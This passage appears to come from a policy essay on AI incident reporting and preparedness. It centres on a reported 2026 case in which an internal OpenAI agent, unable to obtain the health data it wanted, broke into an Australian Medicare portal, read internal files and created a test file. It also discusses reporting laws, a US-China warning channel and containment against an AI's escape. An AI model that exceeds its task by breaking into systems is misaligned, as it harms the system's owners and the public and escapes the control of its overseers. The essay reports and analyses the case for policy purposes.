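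In 2026 the UK assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities and, for the first time, had a red team challenge the assessment. Mengesha and colleagues say the UK still needs a set of AI scenarios and that no British body is responsible for AI capabilities across departments. Cyber Daily reports that the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) tell organisations to test their response plans, train their teams and focus on rapid containment. This advice is sensible, but it leaves each organisation to run its own drills.

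### Who must report an incident?

California's law on frontier models gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours.

The duty in the European Union's Article 73 probably has little effect yet, although Mengesha and colleagues say it has applied since 2 August 2026. The article concerns high-risk AI systems, and the EU has postponed its main rules for those systems until December 2027 or August 2028. A separate EU duty already covers the largest general-purpose models.

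These laws depend heavily on definitions. In California, loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. If an agent broke into a website and hurt nobody, the incident would probably not qualify on that ground. Even if it did, the developer would have to tell a Californian agency, but not the website's owner.

### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into a website in June 2026. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending in Australia. The agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions. It read internal files and created a small test file.

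OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The slow response is more worrying. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of messages that the government tabled in parliament. The last column of the table is this report's own suggestion.

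| Date (Australian time) | What happened | What prepared people would have done |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | OpenAI's monitors would have stopped it after the first refusals, or the agency's staff would have noticed strange commands |
| By 12 August | OpenAI recorded the breach during a review of billions of runs | OpenAI would have sent a preliminary warning within a day or two |
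| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips | OpenAI would have phoned a known contact |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, found the email in a daily check | Somebody on duty would have read it within the hour |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the flaw and alerted the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security authority | The agency would have alerted the Directorate before finishing its own checks |
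| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of the breach | A written rule would have put both on the first day's call list |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, counted 84 days between the access and the email. He counted from 18 June, the date in the United States, but the gap was 83 days by Australian dates. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to discover the breach and at least 29 more to tell anyone in the government.

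A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would therefore have cut the delay from 83 days to about 57, and only better detection could have removed the rest. Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The national audit office had warned about those systems in June 2024, when it found that Services Australia was not well placed to keep its services running or recover after a major cyber incident, as GovTech Review reported in *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The agency accepted ten recommendations. The portal was an old system, and a government advisory, the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, had warned that frontier AI makes such systems more dangerous to keep.

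OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Checking first has some merit, since agencies that receive every vague suspicion will start to ignore them. But the flaw was still there when the agency tested for it in September, so other attackers could have used it in the meantime. The 29 days is about 70 times as long as the roughly 10 hours within which attackers now exploit a newly detected flaw, according to Tony Burke, the home affairs minister.

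OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). The recommendations themselves create no duty and give no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

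The government also plans an AI safety regulator and is considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by AI. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That protection matters because OpenAI found the breach only by searching its old records. If the reporting deadline runs from discovery and a report leads to punishment, a company has a reason not to search.

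### A line between Washington and Beijing

Slow reporting would be more dangerous between rival powers. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called these "SI incidents" rather than "AI incidents", the Chinese State Council's term, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Both governments promised another exchange on AI risks by the end of November.

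Little progress has been visible since then. In a speech reported on 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough. Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel was open.

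An open channel might still fail in a crisis. Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to revive it in 2023 but used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A political quarrel can therefore close a hotline just when an accident is most likely to look like an attack. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) say in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency.

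Officials also cannot share news of a breach that nobody has discovered, and OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to discover the Medicare breach. But Chinese officials who noticed a similar intrusion could call to ask about it. Even if American officials honestly said they didn't know, that might help, provided the Chinese officials believed them.

### Who pays for being ready

Critics of preparedness think it makes disaster seem normal. Brad Evans and Julian Reid argue in *Resilient Life* (2014) that governments which promote resilience teach people to live with danger instead of expecting protection from it. With AI, a few companies create the hazard that everyone else has to be ready for.

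The Medicare breach gives this criticism some support. OpenAI was running a test for its own purposes. Australian analysts worked overnight to check the flaw, six public bodies took part in the review, and the government closed the portal, which researchers had relied on. HeadTopics reports that OpenAI will probably face no penalty. In *a harder target*, an essay on defending small Australian utilities, geomastery objects to making readiness compulsory for them because that puts the cost on those least able to bear it.

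Defenders of preparedness can reply that prevention sometimes fails. The agent did get in, and refusing to prepare would have protected nobody. The objection about cost is also about who pays, which governments can change. The United States taxes oil by the barrel to help fund the response to spills, and it could charge AI developers in a similar way. The complaint about normality is harder to answer. Officials who rehearse an AI emergency every year may well come to see such emergencies as a fact of life, like floods, even though AI emergencies depend on people's decisions to build AI.

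### No aftermath

Prevention lowers *p*, the probability of a disaster in the calculation about Iraq, while preparedness reduces the loss *L*. If preparation would avert a share *e* of that loss, then

expected loss = *p* × *L* × (1 − *e*).

Suppose a cyberattack has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would cost $10 billion. The expected loss is then $1 billion. Prevention that halves the probability reduces this to $500 million, as does preparation that averts half the damage. Together they reduce it to $250 million.

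For human extinction, *e* is zero. Nobody would be left to treat the injured, restore the power or learn from the inquiry, so preparedness in Anderson's sense has no value, however large *L* is. This applies only to extinction. After a disaster that killed most people, the survivors could still use stored food, seeds and medicines.

Mengesha and colleagues include seven scenarios that they class as existential. The only capabilities they found that were unique to those scenarios were for containing computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. Containment is a way of preparing for an AI's escape, but it is also a precaution against extinction, because a plan for surviving an AI that could kill everyone relies on stopping it at a late stage, before the damage is irreversible.

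### Preparing while development continues

Preparedness tends to justify permanent staff, stockpiles, hotlines and drills, but it is hard to say when a government has enough of them. Drill results offer little help, because officials conclude from a bad drill that they need more practice and from a good one that drills work.

Preparedness is not by itself a reason to stop building AI, since planners take the emergency as given. Governments can staff a hotline whether or not they want a pause, which makes preparedness easy to support. Marles responded to the Medicare review by saying that Australia can't run away from the technology and has to work with the companies that make it. Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence but adds that "we have to watch it".

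Mengesha and colleagues say that their method shows governments which capabilities to hold, but not when to invest in them. If a government found that it had 3 of the 12 capabilities it would need after a loss of control over a model, the method would not require the developer to wait.

A law could make that connection. In the United States, a nuclear power station needs an adequate emergency plan before it can operate at full power. On Long Island, New York, county and state officials refused to take part in evacuation planning for the Shoreham plant because they did not believe that people could get away in time. The plant was already built, but in 1989 its owner agreed to close it before it had ever operated commercially. The AI laws in California, New York and the European Union contain no such condition.
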